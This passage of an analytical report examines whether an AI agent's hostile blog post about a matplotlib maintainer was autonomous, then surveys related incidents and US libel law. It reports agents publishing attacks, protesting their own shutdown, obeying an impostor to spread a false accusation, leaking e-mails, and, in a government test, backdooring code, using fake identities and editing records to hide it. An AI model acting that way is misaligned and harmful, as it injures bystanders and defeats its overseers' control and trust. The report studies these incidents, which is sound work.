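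One person couldn't have kept the account active day and night for two and a half days without sleep. Two or three people could have worked in shifts, but it's hard to see why they would bother for a few small code changes. Someone could also have written a script to keep the account busy at night, but a script that finds projects, edits code and answers comments for that long is more or less an agent.

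Shambaugh also thinks the attack came too quickly for a person working by hand. The account researched his history and published posts of about a thousand words back to back. That speed is evidence against a person having typed the post, but a person could have got it from a chatbot in about a minute.

The writing style also doesn't show whether the operator directed the attack. The blog posts are full of habits that Shambaugh associates with AI text, such as dashes, bold type, lists, headings and short questions that introduce a paragraph, and they treat every subject with equal gravity. The operator's statement, by contrast, wanders and has spelling mistakes. A model therefore almost certainly wrote the attack, but its style would be much the same whether a schedule, an order or a person in a chat window had prompted it.

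The agent's posts use the straight apostrophes that programmers use, while the operator's statement has the curly ones that word processors insert. Shambaugh concludes that someone wrote the statement in a word processor and pasted it in. This suggests that a person and a model both wrote for the site, and makes it less likely that one person typed everything or that the agent wrote its operator's confession.

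Apostrophes may also help show who added the disputed line "Don't stand down" to the personality file. In the copy on Shambaugh's blog, that line and the two sentences after it contain four curly apostrophes, and every other apostrophe in the file is straight. The passage therefore probably came from somewhere else, such as a phone or a word processor, which suggests the operator added it. This isn't proof, because models sometimes produce curly apostrophes too, and the operator could have edited the file before publishing it. Even if the operator did add the line, it would be configuration, not an order to attack Shambaugh.

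This evidence shows only that an agent ran the account. The operator had access to the blog and could have published a post written by a chatbot while the agent was busy elsewhere. The agent's record of the commands it used makes this unlikely, though a chatbot could have invented that record too. If this did happen, it would count as the operator directing the attack, because a person would have decided to attack.

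### Putting numbers on the activity record

A small calculation shows how much the 59 hours can settle. Suppose that each of the three explanations starts with a probability of one third. Suppose also that round-the-clock activity is ten times less likely from a human impostor than from an agent, and equally likely from an agent with or without an order. To update the probabilities, multiply each one by the relative likelihood of the evidence under that explanation, then divide by the total:

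- autonomous: 1/3 × 1 = 0.333
- directed: 1/3 × 1 = 0.333
- impostor: 1/3 × 0.1 = 0.033

The total is 0.7, so the new probabilities are about 48%, 48% and 5%. If the factor should be a hundred instead of ten, the probability of an impostor falls to 0.5%, but the other two explanations remain equally likely. A longer run wouldn't distinguish between them either, because GitHub records what an account does but not the messages its operator types.

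Moving from even odds to Shambaugh's 75 to 20 in favour of autonomy requires other evidence that is nearly four times as likely without an order as with one. Two clues would be enough if each were twice as likely without an order. The last column assumes that an impostor would be as likely to produce these clues as a directed agent.

| Explanation | At the start | After the 59 hours | After two such clues |
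|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | 33% | 48% | 78% |
| Directed | 33% | 48% | 20% |
| Impostor | 33% | 5% | 2% |

These numbers are illustrative, but they show that Shambaugh's 75% doesn't require strong evidence about whether the operator directed the attack. Two equally modest clues on the other side would be enough to return it to even odds. Clues should count separately only if they are independent. An operator's statement and an operator's copy of a file shouldn't count as two if both depend on the same person's honesty.

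### What does the 54% measure?

Shambaugh gave two reasons for taking seriously the possibility that a human had posed as the agent: nothing like the attack had happened before, and, by his account, a Tsinghua University study had estimated that humans masquerading as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook. He added that it was unclear whether these people were prompting their agents or doing something more manual. The study, *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), actually measures how irregularly accounts post.

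OpenClaw agents check Moltbook on a timer called a heartbeat. The study assumes that an agent left alone will post at fairly even intervals, while a person prompts an agent whenever they have time. For every account with at least five posts, it calculates the coefficient of variation of the gaps between posts, which is their standard deviation (how widely they vary) divided by their average. An account that posts exactly every four hours has a coefficient of 0, while one with gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours has the same average gap but a coefficient of about 1.3. The study labels accounts below 0.5 autonomous, those above 1.0 human-influenced, and the rest mixed.

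Only 9,838 of the 55,932 accounts had posted often enough to be classified. Of these, 15.3% were classified as autonomous, 29.9% as mixed and 54.8% as human-influenced. The human-influenced figure, which Shambaugh cites, is therefore a share of the more active accounts, not of activity. It represents 5,387 accounts, less than a tenth of all those in the data.

The figure also doesn't count people who masquerade as bots. An account's posts will be irregularly timed if a person writes them all, but also if an operator occasionally tells an agent what to post about, which is the ordinary way to use an agent. If the figure bears on MJ Rathbun at all, it supports the view that the operator directed the agent more than the view that a person was posing as one.

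An account's timing can also be irregular when no person is involved. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, examined the 100 most active accounts still in use on Moltbook in early March and found 99 of them irregular. Yet software was plainly running them, since the median gap between actions was under four minutes, and for the busiest account, with 58,995 actions, it was about a hundredth of a second. The two studies aren't directly comparable, because Zerhoudi and colleagues included comments, which *The Moltbook Illusion* left out, and classed an account as irregular from 0.7 upwards. But their result shows that irregular timing isn't proof of human involvement.

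Sometimes a person disturbs an agent's timing without directing what it does. For *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), researchers ran their own OpenClaw agents on Moltbook and woke them every 20 minutes. When a session ran into a limit on the server or the model service, they restarted it by hand, sometimes at a different pace. These restarts made the agents' timing less even, though the researchers had not asked for any particular post.

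A more serious problem is that Moltbook was offline from 31 January to 3 February, in the middle of the Tsinghua data, after a security breach. (The study describes a 44-hour shutdown, but the start and end times it gives are almost 68 hours apart.) If an automated agent posted exactly every four hours except for one 68-hour gap during the outage, and had 25 gaps in all, its coefficient would be about 1.9 and the method would label it human-influenced. The calculation, as the paper describes it, removes gaps shorter than a second but not the outage. This may have inflated the 54.8%, at least for accounts that posted both before and after the shutdown.

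The study uses the same outage as its main test. Moltbook had cancelled the agents' access keys, so operators had to reconnect them by hand. In the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% of the accounts that posted had irregular timing, which the author took as a sign that people were driving them. That figure may only show which operators were quickest to reconnect their agents. The author also claims the reverse elsewhere in the paper, saying that agents on a timer needed no reconnecting and were back before the human operators.

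The author also acknowledged that there were no posts known to be prompted or unprompted against which to check the method. The project took less than three weeks, from collecting the data to writing the paper, and relied heavily on AI tools, and the author warned that errors might remain.

A sceptic could still point to the study's main finding. It traced six viral themes on Moltbook, including claims of consciousness and a crab religion, and none began with a clearly autonomous account. That might suggest that a famous story about an agent usually has a person behind it. However, the method could classify only four of the six accounts that started the themes, and few accounts counted as autonomous in the first place. If those four had been a random draw from the classified accounts, the chance of finding no autonomous one among them would be

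(1 − 0.153)⁴ ≈ 0.51

So the result had about a 50% chance of occurring. People probably did prompt many of Moltbook's agents, as Willison suspected, but the study can't supply a starting probability for MJ Rathbun. Its method would probably classify MJ Rathbun as autonomous because the account worked at regular intervals. But an operator could still have ordered the attack, since an agent on a timer can keep to its schedule after receiving an order.

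### Did anyone give an order?

The only direct testimony comes from the operator, whose denial Shambaugh quotes in full. The operator says they did not tell the agent to attack Shambaugh's GitHub profile and did not review the post before it went up. Between these two denials, the operator wrote, "I did tell it what to say or how to respond".

That is almost certainly a slip for "did not", though taken literally it is a confession. There are denials on either side of it, and the rest of the statement describes an operator who barely replied. The operator also drops a small word in "I instructed MJ Rathbun create cron reminders". Because the slip apparently reverses the meaning of the statement's most important sentence, the statement's exact wording is weak evidence.

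Whoever wrote the statement probably ran the agent. Shambaugh had asked anyone who claimed the agent to post a unique key from one of its accounts, and the statement appeared on the agent's own blog. But Shambaugh accepts that the operator may have made up the whole thing, including the personality file. An operator who had ordered the attack would also have good reason to deny it, so the denial is weak evidence that they didn't.

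Shambaugh counts the operator's decision to come forward as a sign of autonomy, and the six-day delay, the anonymity and the half-hearted apology as signs of direction. All of these are weak evidence. The operator risked little by making an anonymous statement, and a careless operator who had not directed the attack might also have hidden from an angry public for a week.

The agent's statements are even less reliable. In an argument about responsibility, under a pull request to its website, it wrote that "MJ" had told it to work out issues with maintainers and not "waste tokens arguing" (tokens are the pieces of text that model providers charge for). It said this guidance came only after the matplotlib incident. But it also identified MJ with its own account, so it seemed to be saying that it had instructed itself. The agent may have been repeating notes from its context or inventing an answer,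 and outsiders can't tell which.

The comment matches the operator's later statement on timing, which slightly supports the view that the agent acted autonomously, unless the operator wrote the statement to fit the comment. But the operator claimed to have said only "you should act more professional", while the agent reported two other instructions. Either the agent invented them or the operator left something out. If the operator left out messages sent after the attack, the operator could also have left out one sent before it.

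The apology and the fact that the attack stayed online don't settle whether the agent acted on its own. Shambaugh argues that a troll would not have had the agent apologise and then leave people alone, and that an attentive operator would have taken the attack down. But if the apology followed the operator's advice to act more professionally, the operator was paying some attention. An operator who had ordered the attack and was alarmed by the response might also have wanted an apology. The attack could equally have stayed online because the operator wasn't looking or because the operator saw it and didn't mind.

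The timing is weak evidence that the operator did not direct the attack. It went up in the early hours of Wednesday, and if the operator lives in America, as the file's line about the First Amendment suggests, they may well have been asleep. But people who run coding agents do stay up late. Shambaugh found some clues to the operator's location but kept them private because he didn't want to start a witch hunt.

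One of his readers, Évelyne, argued that the operator did direct the attack. She found its tone too different from the agent's other posts and thought a person was role-playing through the agent. In her view, the operator enjoyed being the character they had created and was hurt when it was refused because of what it was. She thought the operator could then hit back while hiding behind the agent, with the nastiness "just a prompt away".

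Évelyne's theory explains the wounded tone well, and people do get attached to characters they play online. But a model's tone would probably also change if it had been writing about code and then had to write about a refusal. Her other reason is that she had never seen Claude Opus sustain a character so well, but the operator was switching between several models, so Claude Opus may not have written the post. Her theory also requires the operator to have been closely involved that night, and there is no direct evidence of that.

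The operator may have prompted the agent to respond without telling it to attack. For example, the agent may have reported the closed pull request and got back "respond how you want", one of the operator's usual replies. Shambaugh would presumably still count the attack as autonomous, since he allows for "minimal operator involvement". If the operator had replied "call him out", that would count as direction, even though the message is just as short and the public record would look the same.

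Repeated runs in a sealed copy of GitHub would help here too. If several thousand runs produced no hostile post without an order, an order would become the better explanation, whatever the operator says. Without such a test or the operator's chat log, autonomy seems somewhat more likely than direction, mainly because the agent had a schedule, a blog and standing permission to respond, which were enough for it to publish the attack without an order. Shambaugh's 75% estimate for autonomy is reasonable but perhaps a little high, since much of what is known about that set-up comes from the operator, who has the most to gain from the claim that the agent acted alone.

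### Was the RATHBUN coin a motive?

An operator might have directed the attack to make money. Shambaugh lists the RATHBUN coin among the evidence that one did, because it made a pump-and-dump possible. In a pump-and-dump, someone talks up a token they hold and then sells it to the people who believed them. The case of GOAT had shown that a story about an independent AI could make a token valuable, and MJ Rathbun's profile mentioned a wish to earn cryptocurrency.

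The timing doesn't fit very well with a plan to attack Shambaugh in order to sell a coin. The coin appeared more than a day after the attack, and only once the story had taken off on Hacker News. The operator would have had to expect a quarrel over a minor code change to become famous, and Shambaugh sees little reason why anyone would have. A stranger who had read the story more likely created the coin, as he suspects.

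The coin makes more sense as a reason to keep the agent running once it was famous, because anyone who held the coin would gain from each extra day of attention. The operator didn't explain why they left the agent on for six days. Curiosity would also explain leaving it on, and Shambaugh thinks the operator was too interested in the experiment to stop it. Evidence linking the operator to the wallet that created the coin, or to wallets that bought it early, would make the financial motive much more plausible.

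### Does it matter who decided?

Daniel Feenberg, a commenter on Schneier's blog, wrote that nobody can know the agent was autonomous "unless we see the prompt". He is right that autonomy remains unproven, because the prompts and session logs are not public. But he was wrong to add that there is no evidence the agent acted without supervision, since the schedule and the activity at all hours are some evidence of it. He also compared AI to a typewriter, which can't be responsible for anything. The comparison works for responsibility, but a typewriter doesn't publish anything while its owner is asleep, and the dispute is about whether the agent did.

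Shambaugh's wording is open to this objection. In the summary at the top of his follow-up posts, he writes that the agent "autonomously wrote and published" the attack, but he leaves out his estimate of a one-in-four chance that a person was behind it. Willison called the agent "autonomous enough" to answer the closed request with a blog post, which is a judgement about what it could do and doesn't rule out that someone ordered the post.

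Shambaugh replied to the sceptics that the exact scenario doesn't matter. In his earlier post, he called the choice between a few bad people with many agents and a few badly supervised agents "a distinction with little difference". If an operator ordered the attack, harassment now takes little effort and is hard to trace, and if nobody did, agents may turn on people who get in their way. He later added that if an agent can behave this way by accident, someone could easily cause it on purpose, so both dangers can exist at once.

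This is right about the damage to a victim's name, but victims also worry about whether someone wishes them harm. Shambaugh was relieved that he wasn't dealing with an obsessive stranger. If the operator directed the attack, his relief was partly mistaken, because a person did wish him some kind of harm.

The reply is weaker about blame, as the commenter "ag" pointed out. An operator who types "respond how you want" to a program they have stopped checking is careless about everyone the program might interact with, but it would be unfair to hold them guilty of malice just because the evidence can't rule out that they ordered the attack.

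The difference matters even more for safety research. Shambaugh calls the case a first example of "misaligned AI behavior in the wild", meaning that an AI outside the laboratory did harm that its operator hadn't asked for. By his own estimate, there is a 25% chance that it was the more familiar case of a person using a tool to harass someone. Unprompted attacks would increase with the number of agents in use, even if every operator meant well, while the number of ordered attacks depends on how many people want to hurt somebody.

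The remedy also depends on whether the operator directed the attack. If the agent acted unprompted, holding each post for approval, as Curtis's program does, might have prevented the attack. That check wouldn't stop an operator who had ordered the post, because the operator would simply approve it. Stopping that operator would require a model that refuses to write the attack or a website that refuses to publish it.

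## Have other agents harmed or pressured outsiders in the same way?

If agents sometimes attack people without orders, attacks should become more common as more people run agents. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (10 March 2026) is mainly about spam, but it also says that some agents react badly to rejection and gives the attack on Shambaugh as its example.

Yet as of December 2026, there seems to be no second confirmed case of an agent publicly attacking a code maintainer who had rejected its work. *OSS Is Going Just Great*, a sarcastic timeline of AI's effects on open source, lists no such attack except the one on Shambaugh, but its entries stop in March. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* page has only one similar case selected by editors, Ars Technica's invented quotations, which came out of the same affair. A victim who told nobody would be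 missing from both sources, so they are weak evidence that no second attack happened.

In an earlier case, on Christmas Day 2025, agents performing "random acts of kindness" spammed Rob Pike, Guido van Rossum and Anders Hejlsberg, who designed or helped design the programming languages Go, Python and C#. The spam was a nuisance, but it wasn't retaliation.

### An agent that Wikipedia blocked

The closest parallel occurred on Wikipedia a month after the matplotlib attack. In the first week of March 2026, an account called TomWikiAssist began to edit and create articles about AI safety and forecasting. According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, volunteers who check new articles recognised the writing as AI-generated on 6 March. The account then admitted it was an OpenClaw agent using Claude. Wikipedia's rules already forbade using AI to write new articles from scratch, and an editor blocked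 the account.

Blocked users can usually still write on their own talk page. When an editor asked there what the agent was for, it answered at length and named its supposed operator. Another editor posted text that makes Claude refuse to continue. This had silenced the agent the first time, but now it carried on and wrote a complaint about that editor. It accused the editor of incivility for calling it a "clanker" (an insult for robots) and of harassment for trying to shut it down. It also described questions about its operator's identity as an attack on a private person, although it had published a name itself. It couldn't file the complaint formally, so it asked any uninvolved editor to do so. Wikipedia then blocked it from editing the talk page too.

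The agent moved to its own blog and to Moltbook. In a 12 March post, which Gizmodo quotes, it called the block "Fair" but objected to how the editors had treated it. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* quotes the agent's complaint that the editors had "interrogated" it about whether it was "real enough" to have chosen its own topics. The Wikipedian noticed that the blog left out the conduct complaint.

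Like MJ Rathbun, Tom, as the agent called itself, had a broad assignment, an account and a blog, and complained publicly of mistreatment when volunteers enforced a rule against it. But Tom accepted the rule. It criticised what editors had done to it that week and, as far as the reports show, did not search their past for signs of bad character. The editors lost time, and one had to read an accusation of harassment, but there is no sign of lasting damage to anyone's reputation.

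Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of the financial modelling company Covexent, confirmed that he ran Tom, apparently as a private project. He had told the agent to contribute to articles it found interesting, according to Feedbagel's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent After Autonomous Editing and Public Complaints*. He also said he might have suggested that it write about the episode, according to Particle.news' *Wikipedia Blocks AI Agent as Editors Enforce New Ban on LLM-Written Text*. If he did, a person prompted the blog posts, though perhaps not their tone. The editor Tom had accused found that Jacobs had changed the agent's public code between the two attempts to silence it. This suggests that Jacobs knew about the dispute and kept the agent running, so Tom is poor evidence that agents complain about people without being asked.

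### Lobstar Wilde's mistaken gift

An agent can also do something drastic to a stranger by mistake. On 20 February 2026, Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, announced that he had given an agent called Lobstar Wilde a crypto wallet containing $50,000. He wanted it to make $1 million by trading, and HODL FM quotes his post as saying "Told him make no mistakes." Pash was acting as a hobbyist, and there is no indication that OpenAI was involved.

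SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* gives the fullest account. Pash built the agent on OpenClaw and gave it an X account, trading tools and the ability to edit the files that shaped its identity. Strangers then created LOBSTAR, a memecoin named after the agent, much as traders had done with GOAT, and sent 5% of the supply to its wallet. The agent began regularly giving small amounts of LOBSTAR to people who asked for help, usually with a sarcastic remark.

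An X user called treasure David wrote that his uncle had caught tetanus from a lobster and needed 4 SOL, a little over $300, for treatment. The agent tried to send him about that much in LOBSTAR tokens but sent its entire holding of about 53 million.

According to SolanaFloor's summary of the explanation Pash published on 23 February, an over-long tool name crashed the agent's session before the program could save recent information to its notes. When Pash restarted the agent, it still had its personality and long-term notes, but it had lost track of its balance and of the gift from strangers. It bought a small amount of LOBSTAR to give away, checked its wallet, saw 52 million tokens and treated them all as the new purchase. Summer Yue's agent had deleted her e-mails after a similar loss of context. Lobstar Wilde's post about the mistake wrongly gave the intended gift as $4, so an agent's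 description of its acts can be wrong even when it admits a mistake.

SolanaFloor values the tokens at $441,000, while ForkLog gives about $250,000. The recipient reportedly sold them within about 15 minutes for some $40,000, or 9% of the higher figure. The formula for automated pools shows how little money would have been available. If he sold everything into one pool, with no other buyers and no fees, it held only about 5.3 million LOBSTAR and $44,000 in other currency:

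$44,000 × 53 / (5.3 + 53) ≈ $40,000

The stranger gained, and the wallet that lost the tokens had received them for free. Anyone who held LOBSTAR while the stranger was selling probably saw the price drop, but the publicity soon raised it. Within a day, the token's market capitalisation was about $13 million, and by the end of the weekend trading fees and new interest had lifted the agent's wallet above $300,000. Some traders therefore suspected a publicity stunt. Pash's explanation is plausible and unflattering, since he admits that his oversight cost money, but he is the only source for it.

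The Lobstar Wilde case has little in common with a hostile blog post. It also differs from Truth Terminal's in a way that matters to outsiders. Ayrey managed Truth Terminal's wallet himself, while Lobstar Wilde could apparently send money without a person approving the transfer, and nobody could reverse it afterwards. Pash deliberately configured it that way. He wrote that developers should give agents desires and a personality instead of telling them what not to do.

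### A false accusation by e-mail

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) examined what strangers can get an OpenClaw agent to do. The operators were testers, mostly university researchers, who gave each of six agents its own rented virtual machine, an e-mail account, a lasting memory, a command line and access to the chat service Discord. Four agents used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Twenty AI researchers then spent two weeks in February trying to make the agents fail.

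The test closest to the matplotlib case took place after those two weeks. Shapira posed as the owner of an agent called Ash and reported an emergency, saying that a man named Haman Harasha was trying to harm the owner and all Jews. (The name means "Haman the Wicked", after the villain of the biblical Book of Esther.) She told Ash to warn all its contacts and to get other agents to write about him on Moltbook. Ash e-mailed its whole mailing list and some other people. It also tried to post on Moltbook, but its account was suspended for an unrelated reason. Within minutes, several recipients wrote to Shapira about the message.

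Ash spread the accusation without checking it, and might well have done the same with a real person's name. But a person who wasn't Ash's operator ordered the attack. The case therefore supports the worry that people will use agents, including other people's, to harass others, though it doesn't show that an agent would make an accusation on its own.

Other tests harmed people who had merely written to an agent's owner or shared a chat server with the agent. A researcher who was not Ash's owner got it to hand over a list of 124 e-mails, and then the full text of nine that had nothing to do with him. Another agent, Jarvis, refused to reveal an invented person's Social Security number when asked for it directly, but forwarded the entire e-mail that contained it. Ash also removed several researchers from a Discord server because a document that an outsider could edit listed them as banned and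 gave false reasons, such as violence.

One accusation in the study came from an agent that the researchers did not run. Shapira had asked Ash to delete an e-mail containing a made-up password, and Ash had wrecked its own mail set-up in the attempt. After Ash described this on Moltbook, the outside agent put it on an "arrests" list for "credential theft". The charge was false, because Shapira had requested the deletion and approved the drastic method. The outside agent's instructions from its operator are unknown.

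The agents often refused, too. They would not forge the sender's address on an e-mail or publish disinformation in a fake system notice. Two of them rejected a message from a researcher who claimed to be their real owner, whereas Ash believed Shapira. Shapira and colleagues were looking for weaknesses, which a single example can show, and didn't try to estimate failure rates or record every failed attempt. Some details may also change, since *Agents of Chaos — Suggestions* collects proposed corrections based on the chat and session logs.

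When nobody was testing them, the agents very rarely used their timers to pursue a goal independently. They usually asked their owners for detailed instructions, even when the owner had told them to act autonomously, as Ash's had. Faulty scheduling software explains some of this, but the researchers didn't see more initiative after fixing it. OpenClaw agents don't seem to seek conflict by default. MJ Rathbun, which had been told to schedule its own work and not to ask, was probably much more independent than most.

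### Fake identities in a government test

The best evidence that an agent can pressure a maintainer without being told to comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI had records of what its agents did, whereas nobody outside has seen MJ Rathbun's session log. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, covers a cybersecurity exercise that AISI ran 122 times with seven models. The agents had to solve a challenge inside a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given them open internet access and switched off the model providers' filters against cyber misuse.

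In ten of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations without AISI's approval. In the most serious case, an agent using Anthropic's model Mythos 5 proposed malicious code to a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and used several invented identities to press one of them to approve the change. When somebody publicly questioned the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. According to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026), the maintainers the agent targeted had no connection to AISI or the test.

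AISI found no real-world harm, though the maintainer had to spend time on the request and the fake users. The agent's method was more insidious than MJ Rathbun's angry post, which at least came from a self-declared AI. A maintainer who hears from several apparently satisfied users may reasonably take their comments as evidence that the code works.

AISI's staff configured the agents and gave them the task, but nobody prompted or approved the deception. Staff stopped all the runs within about an hour of discovering the deception, while MJ Rathbun's operator left that agent running for six days. AISI accepts part of the blame. It had not told the agents to avoid manipulating people or using the open internet in this way, because such instructions had not seemed clearly necessary. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules.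 The faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation, since agents also overstepped in some runs with correct instructions.

The test itself limits the comparison with ordinary agents. An agent working on a hacking challenge might treat everyone it meets as part of the exercise, and AISI isn't sure when this one understood that its actions were real. MJ Rathbun's job was to repair scientific software, not simulate an attack. AISI also used models in a configuration that the public can't buy, and it saw no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. Still, AISI's case makes the autonomous explanation of the matplotlib attack somewhat easier to believe, because it removes the objection that a model would never act against a maintainer unless told to.

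### Why nobody can give a rate

The pressure on the maintainer apparently came from a single run, so the figure of 10 runs out of 122 (about 8%) isn't the rate at which agents pressure people. The 19 actions were mostly part of one agent's sustained effort, and the runs influenced each other. One agent left public messages telling other agents how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Even if all 122 runs had been independent, one case would give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.02% to 4.5%, and that range would apply only to agents in that exercise.

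The test doesn't reliably rank models either. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, but The Hacker News rightly calls this "a count, not a rate", because AISI's report doesn't establish that the two models faced the same conditions.

Outside the laboratory, an incident is recorded only if somebody notices and reports it. Of the six reports in the AI Incident Database's entry on the matplotlib case, Shambaugh wrote four, and a fifth is Ars Technica's retraction notice. If he had not written about it, there might be no entry. People are least likely to report pressure that works, because a maintainer who gives in to a threat may be ashamed of it, and one who believes invented users are real doesn't know there is anything to report. Without AISI's disclosure, the maintainer in its case could easily have concluded that the culprit was a human criminal.

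Reports that do reach a database may give the wrong cause. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) attributes Lobstar Wilde's gift to a misread request for a donation. According to Pash, the agent understood the request but was wrong about its own balance. Someone counting agents misled by strangers would include this case only if they accepted the summary's explanation.

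The number of agents is also unclear. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026), a safety study of OpenClaw, cites a report of more than 220,000 installations exposed to the internet, but this excludes properly secured installations. Shapira and colleagues mention 2.6 million agents registered on Moltbook in its first weeks, but one person can register many agents or abandon them the next day. Dividing one attack by the second figure gives a rate almost twelve times lower than dividing it by the first.

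Research on pull requests has larger and better-defined samples, but it covers different agents. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury and Ferdous, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Codex alone created over 400,000 pull requests in two months. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compares 37,623 requests from five commercial coding agents with human work. Those requests carry labels that identify the product, and the sample ends in July 2025, before OpenClaw existed. An agent run under an invented name might not carry such a label. On 19 March 2026, Wikipedia editors reported a suspected agent called HermeneuticMind, which had made machine-written edits to a range of articles, ignored warnings and concealed where it was connecting from. They noticed it because of its writing, so an agent that writes better might still be editing undetected.

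The most useful denominator would be the number of times somebody rejected the work of an agent that was able to publish a reply unsupervised. If researchers followed 3,000 such rejections and saw no attack, they could say with 95% confidence that the rate was below about one in a thousand, because at that rate the chance of seeing none would be

(1 − 0.001)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

They would need to choose the rejections without knowing how each had turned out, and to find agents that don't admit to being agents.

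There may be no shared list of known cases. On 14 November 2026, the researcher Matias (2026) asked on the social network Mastodon, "Is anyone collecting examples?" He expected both accidental and deliberate harassment by agents to become more common. He linked to one example, Shambaugh's post from nine months earlier.

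## Who is legally answerable for what such an agent does?

Software is not a legal person, so a court can't fine Truth Terminal or order MJ Rathbun to pay damages. Any liability must fall on people or companies. Calling the software an "agent" doesn't change this, because in law an agent is a person or company that agrees to act for somebody else. The American Law Institute's summary of agency law describes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them.

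The chatbot on Air Canada's website wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after booking his flight. The airline denied liability, arguing that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument and awarded Moffatt $812.02, according to *AB 316* (2025), the California Senate Rules Committee's analysis of a bill on this kind of defence.

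The published accounts of the two main cases mention no lawsuit or criminal charge against Ayrey or MJ Rathbun's operator. A libel suit over the attack on Shambaugh is still possible, because American states generally allow one to three years from publication to sue. Shambaugh would first have to identify the operator.

### Whom could a victim sue?

The operator is the most obvious candidate for legal liability. The developers of the agent software, the model provider and the website that hosts the agent's posts could also be liable, as could the people who created or promoted a token, if one is involved.

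A website such as GitHub is the hardest of these to sue in the United States. Nolo's *Artificial Intelligence, Defamation, and Libel*, a legal guide, explains that Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act stops courts from treating a provider or user of an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. An operator who set up the agent and told it to blog probably can't claim the same protection as a "user" by arguing that the model provider supplied the text, because the law counts anyone responsible even "in part" for creating information as one of its providers. Nolo notes that courts or lawmakers may yet decide that machine-generated text isn't protected at all.

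The model provider could make a different argument, that it never published anything. Defamation requires publication, which means that the statement reaches at least one person other than the victim. A chatbot's provider delivers the answer straight to a reader, but an agent's model returns its text to a program on the operator's machine, where perhaps nobody reads it before the program publishes it through the operator's accounts. In MJ Rathbun's case, a victim would also have to prove which of several providers' models wrote the post.

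Providers also use contracts to protect themselves. The law firm Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that one large provider's updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such a term may decide whether the provider or the customer pays, but it can't take away the rights of an outsider who never signed it.

OpenClaw's developers are less directly connected to the post. They wrote a general tool with a default personality file that included a caution about public acts, but MJ Rathbun's file no longer had that caution. At a discussion held for the Congressional Internet Caucus in October, speakers thought liability was harder to establish when several parties have modified an open-source model (Keith, 2026, *Panel*). The same difficulty applies to agent software that any user can rewrite.

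One of those speakers, Aaron Rieke, a former Federal Trade Commission (FTC) official, said, "The lawyers aren't coming for the model; they're coming for your company." But many agents have no company behind them. MJ Rathbun's operator, for example, seems to have been a private hobbyist.

### Was the attack on Shambaugh libel?

Libel is written defamation. To win in an American court, a plaintiff generally has to show a false statement of fact about them, publication, some fault by the defendant, and harm. Publication is easy to show here, since the agent put the post on a public blog and linked to it. Falsity is much harder to show, because most of what made the post unfair was opinion or selective use of true facts.

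| Claim in the post | Could evidence prove it false? | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Shambaugh closed the request because an agent had submitted it | Yes | True |
| There was "no technical review" | Yes | True |
| He did not close it "because it broke anything" | Yes | True of his reason, but omits that the first version failed the tests |
| The agent's change gained 36% and his own gained 25% | Yes | The numbers may be right, but the comparison misleads |
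| Excluding agents was his personal decision | Yes | False, since it was the project's policy |
| He thought, "If an AI can do this, what's my value?" | Hardly | An invented thought, introduced as a guess |
| He acted from "insecurity" and "prejudice" | No | Opinion |

In *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990), the US Supreme Court held that an opinion can be defamatory if it implies a fact that evidence could disprove, so putting "I think" in front of an accusation doesn't by itself protect the speaker. "I think he takes money from a rival project" implies a payment, which bank records could disprove, but "I think he is insecure" implies no such fact. The agent also set out most of the facts behind its reasoning, so readers could see how poor the reasoning was.

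A libel suit over this post would probably fail even if the operator had written all of it. The clearest falsehood in the table, that the policy was Shambaugh's own, would hardly hurt his reputation with most people. His best claim would rest on the invented details that he says the post presented as fact, but only if they were false in a way that damaged his reputation. He would then have to show harm. He lost hours to the dispute, but that is not in itself damage to his reputation, and no employer is known to have believed the agent.

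The law is much better suited to false accusations that can be checked. If the name in the e-mail that Ash sent to its contacts had belonged to a real man, he would have had a strong claim against the person who ordered the e-mail. The restaurant in the invented example of Dana's agent would also have a strong claim, because an inspection record can show whether its kitchen was dirty.

### Can an operator be at fault for a post they never read?

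Dana had not seen the review that called the kitchen dirty, but whether that helps her depends on who the victim is. Under *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), a private person must prove at least negligence, a failure to take reasonable care, while a public figure must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or had serious doubts about it.

An operator who never reads the agent's posts can't know that one is false, and will seldom have serious doubts about it. The actual-malice rule therefore gives operators a reason not to check, at least when their agents write about politicians and celebrities. Shambaugh was a private person when the agent attacked him, and the Supreme Court has held that defendants can't make someone a public figure by attacking them.

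Negligence doesn't require the operator to have read anything, because the carelessness can lie in the set-up. A common way to think about reasonable care comes from a 1947 case about a runaway barge, in which Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by its size (L). Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

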